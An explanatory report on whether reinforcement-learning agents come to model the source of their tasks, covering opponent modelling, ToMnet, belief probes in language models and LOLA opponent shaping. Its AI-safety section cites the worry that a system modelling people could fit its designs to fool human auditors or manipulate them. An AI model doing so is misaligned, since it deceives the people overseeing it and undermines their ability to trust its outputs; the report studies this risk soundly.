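# Do Learners Come to Model the Source of Their Tasks? The Precedent of Opponent Modelling and Machine Theory of Mind

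## What would it mean for a learner to model the source of its tasks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that brought more reward more likely. A programmer may write the agent's tasks by hand, a random process may draw them, or a second learning system may produce them and adjust them to how well the agent is doing. This report calls the agent the student and whatever produces its tasks the generator. It asks what, if anything, the student comes to represent about the generator.

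Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies agents that share an environment, and researchers in the field have built agents that predict and sometimes influence what the others do. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis on generated tasks, Jiang (2023) argues that training on a curriculum is itself a multi-agent problem, since it always involves a student and a teacher. If so, the field's findings on how agents model each other should be relevant to students and task generators. How far they apply depends on what "modelling the source" means, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

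### Agents, episodes and games

At each step, the agent observes the state *s* and picks an action *a*. Its *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a) and gives the agent a reward. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a terminal state or a step limit. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later ones discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is below 1. Learning means changing the policy to raise the expected return. Most single-agent algorithms assume that the transition probabilities and the rewards stay the same over time (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*).

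Often the agent sees only part of the state, which is called *partial observability*. A robot in a maze sees the nearest walls but not the exit. Two junctions that look the same may require different turns, but a policy that depends only on the current view must treat them identically. The usual remedy is *memory*, typically a recurrent neural network, which condenses past observations and actions into an internal state that the policy can use. If this memory is emptied before each new task, the student can hardly respond to what happened in the last one. A *trial* is a series of episodes across which the student keeps its memory and over which its return is summed. Adapting through memory, without changing the network's weights, is called *in-context learning*.

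An environment with several agents is a *stochastic game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, but the transitions, T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), and the rewards depend on all the agents' actions. The agents' interests may coincide, conflict, or do some of both. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses "opponent" for any other agent, friendly or hostile. Likewise, an *opponent model* is an agent's representation of another agent's policy, goal, belief or type, whether or not the two compete.

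### Levels and the generator that fills them in

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) formalises generated tasks using an environment that is only partly specified. It takes the ordinary single-agent problem with partial observability and adds a set Θ of free parameters, which enter the transition function. In its navigation example, the student has to reach a goal, and the free parameters are the positions of the obstacles. In a second example, they are extra forces that push a robot about, with a new value at every time step. Choosing a setting θ from Θ completes the environment, and the resulting task is called a *level*. In the standard version, as Jiang notes, θ is not among the student's observations, so the student has to find out about the level by acting in it.

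In this scheme, a generator is a function that takes the student's current policy and returns a probability distribution over settings of θ. The simplest generator ignores its input and draws θ uniformly at random, which is called domain randomization. Another selects the θ on which the student's return is lowest. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, searches for settings with high *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return in a setting and the student's return there.

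### One maze, three sources

In a minimal maze, a corridor forks into a left and a right arm, with the exit at the end of one. The student cannot see round the corner and has time to try only one arm. It earns 1 if the exit is there and 0 if not. It keeps its memory from level to level.

Suppose a coin flip decides which arm holds the exit. The only thing to learn about this generator is how often it puts the exit in each arm, and a representation of those frequencies is a *distribution model*. If the coin is fair, the student finds the exit half the time whatever it does. If the coin favours the left arm seven times in ten, always going left earns 0.7 per level on average, and knowing more about the coin would not raise that.

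Suppose a rule now places the exit instead of the coin. After a success the exit moves to the other arm, and after a failure it stays where it was. A student with a *reactive model*, a representation of how the next level depends on what the student has done, can find the exit on every level after the first by switching arms each time. A distribution model does badly here. A student that counts past exits and goes to the arm with the higher count (left in a tie) succeeds on one level in three, whereas random guessing would succeed on half. The student does this badly even though its estimate of the exit frequencies converges on the correct value, half for each arm.

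Both have counterparts in game theory. The counting student resembles fictitious play, a method from 1951 that treats the observed frequencies of an opponent's moves as a fixed strategy. The maze rule resembles Tit-for-Tat, the strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that Tit-for-Tat counts as stationary because it depends on past actions and not on which round it is. The maze rule, which reacts but does not learn, is stationary in the same sense.

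Finally, let a designer place the exit, someone who wants the student to fail and knows its method, though not the outcome of any random choice it makes. If the student goes left with probability q, the designer uses the arm it is less likely to enter, and the success rate is the smaller of q and 1 − q. The counting student and the switching student are both fully predictable, so neither ever finds the exit. The best available is q = ½. The long-run success rates follow by arithmetic:

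| Student's method | Fair coin | Reacting rule | Hostile designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes where the exit has been most often | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Switches arms every time | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks an arm at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Something similar happens outside toy examples. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes an experiment that Michael Littman published in 1994, using a simplified two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained one policy with ordinary Q-learning, which treats the other player as part of the environment, and another with minimax Q-learning, which assumes that the other player tries to minimise the learner's reward. Both learned for a million time steps. Against an opponent that followed fixed heuristics, the ordinary learner won 76.3 per cent of episodes and the minimax learner 53.7 per cent, because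 the ordinary learner's policy exploited weaknesses in the heuristics. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. The ordinary learner lost every episode, while the minimax learner won 37.5 per cent, short of the theoretical 50 per cent, probably because its training had not fully converged. The minimax learner's assumption about its opponent's goal is a crude version of the third kind of representation, though it was programmed in rather than learned.

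The third kind is an *agent model*, which represents the generator as pursuing a goal and lets the student predict the generator's choices in new circumstances. The last column of the table does not by itself show why a student would need one, since the student could arrive at random choice by trial and error without representing a designer. An agent model helps when something changes. Suppose we add a third arm, too long for the student to reach its end before time runs out. The distribution model has no count for this arm and the reactive model has no entry for it, but a student that models the designer's goal can infer that the exit will be there from now on. This case is realistic, since Dennis and colleagues show that an adversary whose reward rises as the student's return falls tends to build mazes with unreachable goals.

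An agent model differs from a reactive model in how it generalises. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe every opponent, including those that learn, by a function from the history of observations to a policy, and a long enough table from histories to levels would cover the designer too. But the table would need an entry for the third arm, and experience with two arms doesn't supply one. An agent model is a short description (a goal, a set of options, some beliefs about the student) that lets the learner fill in the missing entries ahead of experience.

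In familiar circumstances, the two can coincide exactly. For example, a designer convinced that the student always re-enters the arm it tried last would put the exit in the other arm every time, producing the same levels as the rule above. Because the levels are identical, an observer could distinguish the designer from the rule only if the circumstances changed.

A hostile designer also creates a regress. A student that modelled the designer's conviction would switch arms, a designer who foresaw the switch would move the exit back, and so on. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues reserve the label "theory of mind" for algorithms that reason this way, assuming that the opponent is modelling them. They note that someone has to specify the lowest-level strategies in advance, and that finding the best response at each level can take a lot of computation.

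### Why a learning counterpart is hard to predict

The coin, the rule and the designer all kept to one way of placing the exit. A generator that learns does not, and neither does any other learning agent. Consider agent *i* in a stochastic game, and write a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the others and π₋ᵢ for their joint policy. From where agent *i* stands, the probability of reaching state s′ is an average over what the others might do:

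Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over a₋ᵢ.

If the other agents keep their policies fixed, the left-hand side is also fixed, so agent *i* faces an ordinary single-agent problem and single-agent algorithms suffice. If the others learn, π₋ᵢ changes, and so do the apparent dynamics of the environment, even though T stays the same.

Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors. If A always plays rock, B's best response is always to play paper. When A's learning algorithm updates its policy, B's best response changes, even though the situation looks the same to B. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*, or the moving-target problem, and it gets worse the less the agents know about each other's policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy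 and the game stay fixed, because the other agents have updated their policies. Single-agent algorithms then lose their convergence guarantees.

A student with a learned generator is in much the same position, with levels in place of the other players' moves. If its success rate falls, its policy may have got worse, or the levels may have got harder. The student also partly causes the drift, because the generator's changes depend on the student's behaviour.

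None of this forces the student to model anything. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the known algorithms by how they cope with a changing opponent, in order of sophistication:

1. *Ignore*: proceed as though the environment were stationary.
2. *Forget*: discard old experience and track the recent past.
3. *Respond to target opponents*: prepare for an opponent from an assumed class, such as one that minimises one's reward.
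4. *Learn opponent models*: infer from observation how the opponent behaves, and plan against that.
5. *Theory of mind*: assume that the opponent is doing the same.

They also separate opponents that do not adapt from those that adapt slowly and those that change abruptly. The two scales interact. If a generator drifts slowly, a student can do fairly well by forgetting older tasks, which amounts to keeping a distribution model up to date, and an agent model may not improve results enough to justify its complexity. Prediction can help more when the generator's next move depends strongly on what the student has just done. Albrecht and colleagues use the term *agent modelling* for learning explicit models of other agents that predict their actions from their past ones. That definition covers all three of the representations in the maze, so evidence of "agent modelling" in the literature is not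 necessarily evidence of an agent model in the narrower sense used here.

### The motive from AI safety

Some proposals for safer AI rely on systems that have no model of people, or no model of their own situation. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for the first kind. If a system without a model of people designs a transit network that looks good to its human auditors, that is fair evidence that the network is good, whereas a system that models people may have fitted the design to the auditors. A psychological model also makes manipulation easier, and a bug in a system that contains one can do worse damage. The essay suggests that training in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to produce such models than training on human text and video, but concedes that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers. This concern seems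 stronger when the source of tasks is adaptive, because levels that respond to the student carry information about the source's objective, and a student that uses this information may earn a higher return. That inference goes beyond the essay, and representing a learned generator as something that makes mazes harder is far from modelling human psychology. Still, an adaptive source would give a system that had never encountered a human a reason to represent a designer.

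## How do agents represent another agent's policy, goals and beliefs?

A simple way to represent another agent is to list the kinds of agent it might be and keep a probability for each. Researchers call the entries *types*. Each type is a complete policy, so it gives a probability for every move the other agent could make, and Bayes' rule turns the moves it does make into evidence about its type:

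P(type | moves) ∝ P(type) × P(first move | type) × P(second move | type) × …

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probabilities.

### Rock-paper-scissors against an unknown type

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors belongs to one of three types. The "copies" type usually repeats the learner's last move, the "beats" type usually plays the move that would have beaten it, and the "random" type plays each move with probability 1/3. The first two types make their usual move with probability 0.8 and each of the other two moves with probability 0.1. The learner doesn't know which type it faces, so it starts by assigning probability 1/3 to each.

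Suppose the opponent's next two moves would each have beaten the learner's previous move. A move like this has probability 0.8 under "beats", 0.1 under "copies" and 1/3 under "random". Squaring these gives 0.64, 0.01 and 0.11 (the equal priors cancel), and dividing by the sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.84, 0.01 and 0.15. To choose its next move, the learner averages the three policies using these weights. If it last played rock, it expects paper with probability 0.72, so it should play scissors, which would win 72 per cent of the time and lose 14 per cent.

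If the true type is missing from the list, the posterior probabilities don't show it. They still add up to one, and the weight goes to whichever listed type fits best, even if it fits badly. Sometimes this does no harm. For example, an opponent that beats the learner's last move 65 per cent of the time matches no listed type exactly, but the posterior settles on "beats", and the learner is still right to play scissors after playing rock.

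It can also fail badly. Suppose an opponent always plays the move that *loses* to the learner's last one. The learner could win every round by repeating its move. But each of the opponent's moves has probability 0.1 under both "beats" and "copies" and 1/3 under "random", so after five of them the learner is 99.5 per cent sure that it faces a random player. It splits the remaining belief evenly between "beats" and "copies", and the best reply to that mixture is the move that defeats a copier and draws with a beater. After rock, that is paper. The opponent plays scissors, and the learner loses every round, which is worse than guessing.

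A learner that uses types also assumes that its opponent's type stays the same. If the opponent beats the learner's last move for ten rounds and then switches to copying it, the learner loses the next ten rounds, because each new observation cancels only one earlier observation. A fixed list of types is therefore a poor fit for a task generator that learns.

Types are one of many ways to model another agent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the field and characterises a model by what it predicts about the other agent, such as its actions, goals or beliefs. A learner can often check predictions about actions by seeing what the other agent did. It may find out the agent's goals later, but it may never find out the agent's beliefs.

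### Three neural designs

A programmer can add types to the list but has to think of each one. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) replaced the list with a neural network. The agent chooses its actions with a Q-network, which estimates the expected return of each available action, while a second, smaller network models the opponent from statistics that the researchers chose by hand. In a soccer game on a six-by-nine grid, these statistics include the opponent's latest move, how often it has taken the ball, and how often it has made moves such as approaching the agent or retreating towards its own goal.

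The opponent network condenses the statistics into a hidden vector, which the agent uses in one of two ways. In the simpler version, the Q-network takes the vector as an extra input. In the other, called a mixture of experts, several networks each estimate the returns, and the vector determines how much weight each estimate gets. This resembles averaging over types, except that what each expert represents is learned. In the basic form of both versions, the opponent network is trained only on errors in the estimated returns, not to predict the opponent's moves.

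The soccer opponent followed fixed rules and chose at random, before each game, whether to attack or defend. A standard Q-network that treated the opponent as part of the environment averaged a reward of 0.616, compared with 0.660 for the simpler version and 0.675 for the mixture. The gain came from games against an attacker, where the standard network scored 0.811 and the two new designs scored 0.875 and 0.870, close to the 0.897 of a network trained only against attackers. Against a defender, all three scored within 0.02 of a network trained only against defenders. He and colleagues also tried training the opponent network to predict the opponent's next action, but this made little difference, raising the simpler version's average to 0.672 and lowering the mixture's to 0.664.

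Their second test used records of people playing quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players can interrupt the question to answer it. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5. The opponent statistics were the number of questions answered, the average point of interruption and the error rate. The standard network averaged 0.95 points and the mixture 1.29. The difference was greatest against the most patient players, who let at least three quarters of the question go by. The standard network lost an average of 1.01 points per question against them, while the mixture gained 0.56 and the simpler version 0.81. The standard network had adapted to the majority, who interrupted earlier.

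These agents represent an opponent's habits, which is not enough in some tasks. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a cooperative game. Two agents collect coins of three colours on a grid, and each has a secretly assigned colour. Both receive the same reward, which is the squared number of coins in the first agent's colour, plus the squared number in the second's, minus the squared number in the third colour. An agent that does not know its partner's colour cannot tell which of the other two colours raises the reward and which lowers it.

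The agent of Raileanu and colleagues infers another agent's goal by using its own policy network as a model of the other agent. The network takes three inputs: the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other agent's goal. To form the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other's position on the grid and searches for the goal that makes the other's latest action most likely. It searches by gradient descent on the guess, typically with ten small adjustments per move, while the network's weights stay fixed. It then uses the resulting guess as an input to its own policy.

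Agents trained for comparison to predict their partner's next action were right about half the time, yet they collected as many coins in the harmful colour as in their partner's. The agents that inferred goals collected clearly more of their partner's. In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, the goal-inferring agents won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against the other designs, which won 15 to 20 per cent. One of the beaten designs was adapted from He and colleagues' method but lacked the hand-picked statistics, so the result doesn't show how the original would have performed. Across three games, the inferred goal was right in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes, where a guess counted as right only if it stayed right until the end. An agent given the true goal as an input still won the ingredients game by a large margin.

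The method depends on the other agent being similar. In the third game, one player had to hold a door open for the other, and the method's advantage shrank, partly because an agent could interpret its partner only after learning both roles itself. Similarly, a student in a maze could not use its own policy to simulate a generator that places walls. The method also cannot represent a partner who is mistaken about the agent's goal, because the agent simulates its partner using its own true goal in place of the partner's guess.

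Both designs assume that the agent can watch the other one. *LIAM*, the method in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is for cases where it cannot. An encoder condenses what the agent itself has seen and done into a short vector, which the policy receives along with the current observation. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct from this vector what the other agent observes and does. In one task, the other agent's observations included the modelling agent's colour. After ten time steps, the decoder recovered that colour and the other agent's action with over 90 per cent accuracy. The agent thus represented some of what the other could see, which is a step towards representing what it knows.

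### ToMnet, a network trained to predict agents

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others *theory of mind*. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) tried to produce this ability in a neural network, ToMnet, by training it to make predictions about new agents. ToMnet only observes as agents move around small grid mazes. Its observations include the whole maze and every move, but not the agents' rewards, policies or identities. Before each prediction, it may receive a few past episodes of the same agent and the beginning of the current one.

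ToMnet consists of three networks:

1. The *character network* turns each past episode into a vector and adds the vectors up. The sum, the character embedding, stands for what is constant about the agent, such as its preferences.
2. The *mental-state network* takes the current episode so far, together with the character embedding, and produces a second embedding for the agent's present state.
3. The *prediction network* takes both embeddings and the current state of the maze. Its outputs are the probability of each next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object, and a map of the squares it is likely to visit, with later visits counting for less.

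Training adjusts all three networks together to make the predictions more accurate. The weights come to encode what the agents have in common, and the embeddings encode what is specific to the observed agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the embeddings to a posterior, and their first experiment tests this comparison directly.

**Random agents.** Each agent ignored the maze and chose among five actions (four directions and staying put) with fixed probabilities. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities, whose parameter α determines how lopsided they are. Most agents almost always repeated one action at α = 0.01, whereas agents mixed their actions at α = 3. For each value of α, the researchers trained a ToMnet on 1,000 agents, then showed it up to ten single moves by a new agent.

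The best possible prediction is known here. If an agent has made a particular move *c* times out of *n*, the probability that it will make that move next is (c + α) / (n + 5α). After one observed move, the probability of a repeat is 96 per cent at α = 0.01 and 25 per cent at α = 3. ToMnet learned to approximate the optimal predictions, and when trained on a mixture of both kinds of agent, it also learned to infer which kind it was observing.

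"Machine Theory of Mind" also tested networks on kinds of agent that were not in their training, much like giving an observer an agent whose type is missing from its list. The networks predicted the familiar kind better. The formula shows why: after seeing one action, an observer that expects agents to keep repeating the same action would give a repeat a probability of 96 per cent, when the right figure for the new population is 25 per cent. More observations would correct the mistake, since the observer's prior allows for every possible set of action probabilities. With a short list of types, more observations can't correct the mistake in this way if the right type is missing.

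**Goal-driven agents.** The next agents saw the whole maze, which contained four objects, and planned optimal routes. Each agent had its own reward for every object, usually high for one and close to zero for the rest, and lost 0.01 per step. After watching one past episode, ToMnet broadly predicted what the agent did in a new maze. Even with no past episodes, it predicted sensible moves, such as taking the only object within reach. In another test, a fifth of the agents lost 0.5 per step, so they usually went for the nearest object. ToMnet predicted that an agent that had made a long detour for an object would seek the same object again from anywhere in the maze, and that an agent that had taken the nearest object would take whatever was nearest next time.

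ToMnet gave similar embeddings to agents with the same favourite object when its character embedding was restricted to two numbers, even though it never had to output a reward function.

**Deep-learning agents.** The third population consisted of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to visit a subgoal and then consume a preferred object. Some were blind but had memory, some saw a five-by-five window but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on another 120. They made four agents from each network by relabelling the objects, so there were fewer distinct networks than agents. The table gives the prediction errors on the test agents.

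| Parts of ToMnet in use | Next action | Object consumed | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction network alone | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character network | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

For next actions, the fall from 1.12 to 0.73 means that the typical probability ToMnet gave to the agent's actual action rose from about 33 to 48 per cent. Past episodes mattered most for predicting which object an agent would consume, as one would expect, since its preference did not change between mazes. When the researchers gave the complete ToMnet a different agent's character embedding, the action error rose to 1.69, worse than with no embedding at all, so the network was evidently using the embedding.

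It also picked up a pattern that the researchers had not known about. After they limited how much information the embeddings could carry, the sighted agents without memory fell into two groups, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

### Do agents act on what they believe?

Psychologists test for theory of mind with the Sally-Anne task. A child sees Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket is predicting her behaviour from Sally's belief, which the child knows is false.

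Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this for ToMnet. When an agent reached its subgoal, there was a one-in-ten chance that the other four objects would instantly change places. ToMnet saw every swap, but agents saw only two squares in each direction. An agent could react to a swap within that range, but a swap further away did not change its next move, even when its favourite object was no longer where the agent had last seen it.

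In hand-built mazes, agents had to walk past their favourite object to reach a subgoal. Seeing the objects swapped made an agent much less likely to turn back towards its favourite object's old position, while a swap out of its sight had no effect. ToMnet predicted this pattern for agents it had not trained on. It also did so in randomly generated mazes, although its predictions did not change sharply at two squares and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. When agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet estimated their range from past behaviour and adjusted its predictions. Its predictions showed the same pattern when it was trained on data without swaps.

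In the last experiment, ToMnet had to predict the agents' beliefs as well as their behaviour. The agents learned to report where they thought each object was by giving a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being absent. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view would more often report false beliefs.

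### Beliefs or regularities?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still doubt that ToMnet represents beliefs. ToMnet is trained to make accurate predictions, and it can use any regularity that helps it do so. For example, it could learn that changes more than two squares away don't affect an agent's next move. That rule gives the right answers on the gridworld Sally-Anne test but involves only distances and moves, not beliefs.

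The run without swaps is the best evidence against this objection. Objects in the training data never moved, so ToMnet could not have learned a rule about swaps from examples of them. It was generalising to new circumstances, which is how the first section distinguished an agent model from a table of past reactions. But ToMnet may simply have learned from ordinary episodes that short-sighted agents respond mostly to nearby squares and otherwise keep going where they were going. It would then also predict that distant swaps have little effect. The experiment does not distinguish this from a representation of what the agent believes. A better test would give agents a second source of information, such as a signal announcing distant swaps, so that an agent could know about a swap without being near it.

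The belief reports do not settle the question either. An agent's movements contain enough information to predict its reports, but the researchers supplied those reports as training labels and note that they had no influence on what the agents did. The researchers also doubt that the method will scale, because it needs access to other agents' internal states.

An experiment with simulated cars shows that good predictions from character and state embeddings do not prove that a network attributes beliefs. *Theory of Machine Networks* (Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez, 2018) simplified ToMnet's architecture and applied it to 54 cars. The network predicted a car's next movement from its recent throttle, brake and steering inputs and the resulting movements. It trained on 42 cars and reached a mean squared error of 0.004, against 0.008 on the 12 cars it had not seen. Cars have no beliefs, but they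 have lasting characteristics and passing states, such as the temperature of the tyres, so an architecture with one representation for each suits them too. The result is weakened by the lack of a comparison with a simple rule such as "the car will keep moving as it just did", which might do quite well at ten measurements a second.

Rabinowitz and colleagues reply to this before describing any experiments. People understand one another without knowing anything about each other's neurons. On this view, a model of another mind should be judged by how much it helps with prediction and planning rather than how closely it matches the mechanism inside. If a network predicts what an agent with a false belief will do, in a wide enough range of situations, there is no further fact about whether it "really" represents the belief. The researchers conclude that such a theory of mind can arise simply from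 observing competent agents that see only part of their world, and they do not credit their architecture with a special ability.

The reply is reasonable, but it depends entirely on the range of situations. In the maze example, only a change of circumstances could distinguish the designer from the rule.

### Looking for beliefs inside language models

Another approach is to look inside the network, as Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model that had learned from text rather than from watching agents. They gave it short stories. In one, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces it with almond milk. The barista sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The story is followed by a statement about what is in the pitcher, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk."

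The researchers recorded the activity of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. They then used each head's activations to train *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of their inputs. One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and the other whether the barista would think it true. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most probes for the barista's belief did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

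This result is hard to attribute to a trivial cue. The barista accepts only the true statements if she sees the exchange, and only the false ones if she doesn't. Because each story comes in both versions and with both statements, a head that encoded only what is in the jug, or only whether she was watching, would leave the probe at 50 per cent. The successful heads must combine the two. However, the story states explicitly whether the barista saw the exchange, so the model does not have to work out what she perceived.

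A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the model used what the probes found, Zhu and colleagues changed its activations while it answered questions about a character's beliefs. They shifted the activations in the direction that the probes associated with "the character thinks so, but it is false". Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while shifts in random directions had no effect. Accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95 to 85 per cent. The share of stories for which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose from 31 to 58 per cent, so the intervention did more than make the model favour the false-belief answer.

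With a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the gain looks much more like a shift in bias. False-belief accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. In both models, the direction found on one task also improved false-belief answers on two others, in which the model had to predict a character's action or infer a belief from an action. This is some evidence of a shared representation, but it comes from two small models and from stories built on a single template.

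The mixed evidence is partly due to the lack of an agreed definition. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, offers what he presents as the first rigorous one. It has two stages. A learning process *f* takes an agent, or a class of agents, and returns a model *m*. The model then takes an environment and returns "insights" about the agent in it:

f : agents → models,  m : environments → insights

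ToMnet fits this scheme quite well. The character network corresponds to *f*, since its embedding turns the prediction network into a model of one particular agent, and the predictions are the insights. But Cuzzolin deliberately leaves open what counts as an insight, so likely future behaviour, intentions and emotions all qualify. The network that predicts cars would also satisfy the definition if cars counted as agents.

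The eight principles that accompany the definition are more demanding. Among other things, a machine theory of mind should keep learning throughout its life, learn from interaction as well as observation, look for evidence that would resolve ambiguities, and handle nested beliefs of the form "I think that you think". It should also explain behaviour as well as predict it, which Cuzzolin regards as the difference between theory of mind and pattern recognition. ToMnet does not meet most of these requirements, since its weights stay fixed after training and it does not interact with agents or seek out informative observations. However, the principles describe an ideal based on human psychology and do not provide a test for whether a network represents a particular belief.

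### What the designers supplied

The designers of all these systems helped agent models form, first by varying the agents to be modelled. The soccer opponent changed its mode between games, the coin collectors received new goals in every episode, and ToMnet observed whole populations of agents. This variety makes it useful for a network to represent the particular agent it faces. If ToMnet had observed only one agent with fixed preferences, it could have absorbed those preferences into its weights, leaving no differences between agents for the character embedding to encode.

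The training also took a lot of data. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

The designers also provided privileged information. He et al. chose the opponent statistics by hand. Raileanu et al. let their agents see the whole grid and play with partners built like themselves. LIAM was trained to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions, and ToMnet saw parts of the maze that were hidden from the agents it was watching. A student in a generated maze, by contrast, typically sees only a few squares around it and a reward.

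Finally, ToMnet was trained only to predict. It had no task of its own, and "Machine Theory of Mind" lists putting it inside an acting agent as future work. The basic agents of He and colleagues come closest to an ordinary student, because they learned about their opponents from reward alone, but even they had a separate network and separate inputs for modelling those opponents. These results don't settle whether a learner with neither a prediction objective nor a dedicated network and inputs comes to model another agent. They also don't settle whether it can model an agent that is still learning, since the agents ToMnet observed had already finished training.

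## How can an agent take another agent's learning into account?

An agent that is still learning is hard to predict because its behaviour keeps changing, partly in response to the agent trying to predict it. For example, a shopkeeper who gives in to every haggler makes a sale each time, but also teaches customers to haggle.

A *naive learner* improves its own return as though the other agents were a fixed part of the environment. A *learning-aware* agent takes into account that the others learn from what it does. If it also chooses its behaviour to steer their learning in a direction that benefits it, this is called *opponent shaping*. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA, which they believed was the first method of this kind for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Most later methods are attempts to fix its flaws.

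### Deriving the LOLA update

Suppose two agents have policies that depend on parameters θ₁ and θ₂ respectively. In practice each would be a long list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, but the argument can be followed by treating each as a single number. Agent 1's expected return is V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and agent 2's is V₂(θ₁, θ₂). The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for the derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂.

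A naive agent 1 takes a step of size δ in the direction that raises its own return:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

This treats θ₂ as a constant. But if agent 2 is also a naive learner, with step size η, it is about to change its parameter by

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Agent 1's parameter appears on the right-hand side, because what agent 2 finds profitable depends on how agent 1 behaves. A LOLA agent therefore asks what its return will be after agent 2 has taken this step, and tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step, this is approximately

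V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

Differentiating with respect to θ₁, with the product rule for the second part, gives

∇₁V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₁∇₂V₁ + η · ∇₂V₁ · ∇₁∇₂V₂

The expression starts with the naive gradient. The middle term corrects it for the place where agent 2 will be after its step, and the last term captures agent 1's influence on where that place is. Foerster and colleagues wanted to concentrate on the influence, so they dropped the middle term. Their update is

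θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ (∇₁V₁ + η · ∇₂V₁ · ∇₁∇₂V₂)

The added term is the product of two quantities. The first, ∇₂V₁, is how much agent 1 would gain if agent 2's parameter rose. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, is how much a rise in agent 1's parameter would strengthen agent 2's incentive to raise its own. If both are positive, agent 1 should raise θ₁ even if this somewhat lowers its immediate return. If a change in agent 2's parameter wouldn't affect agent 1's return, or agent 1 can't affect agent 2's incentive, the term is zero and LOLA reduces to naive learning.

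The derivation uses an agent model in the strict sense of the maze example. The model contains the other agent's goal, V₂, and a rule for how that agent pursues it, so it yields predictions about policies that agent 1 has never tried. But a programmer wrote this model into the update rule, so the LOLA agent did not have to discover that the other agent learns.

### Cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

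In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator −3. Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, yet mutual defection is worse for both than mutual cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues used the version in which the same two players meet repeatedly, with a discount factor of 0.96. Their agents remembered only the last round, so a policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

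Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability *a* after the other player has cooperated and with probability *b* after it has defected. Ignoring discounting, a partner that always cooperates averages 2*a* − 3 points per round, and one that always defects averages 2*b* − 2. The partner therefore does better by cooperating when *a* exceeds *b* by more than one half. A naive agent has no reason to create this gap if its partner doesn't yet respond to it, because each cooperation loses it a point. LOLA's extra term gives the agent a reason, because it accounts for how the gap teaches the partner to cooperate, which gains the agent two points per round. Tit-for-Tat has the widest possible gap, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.

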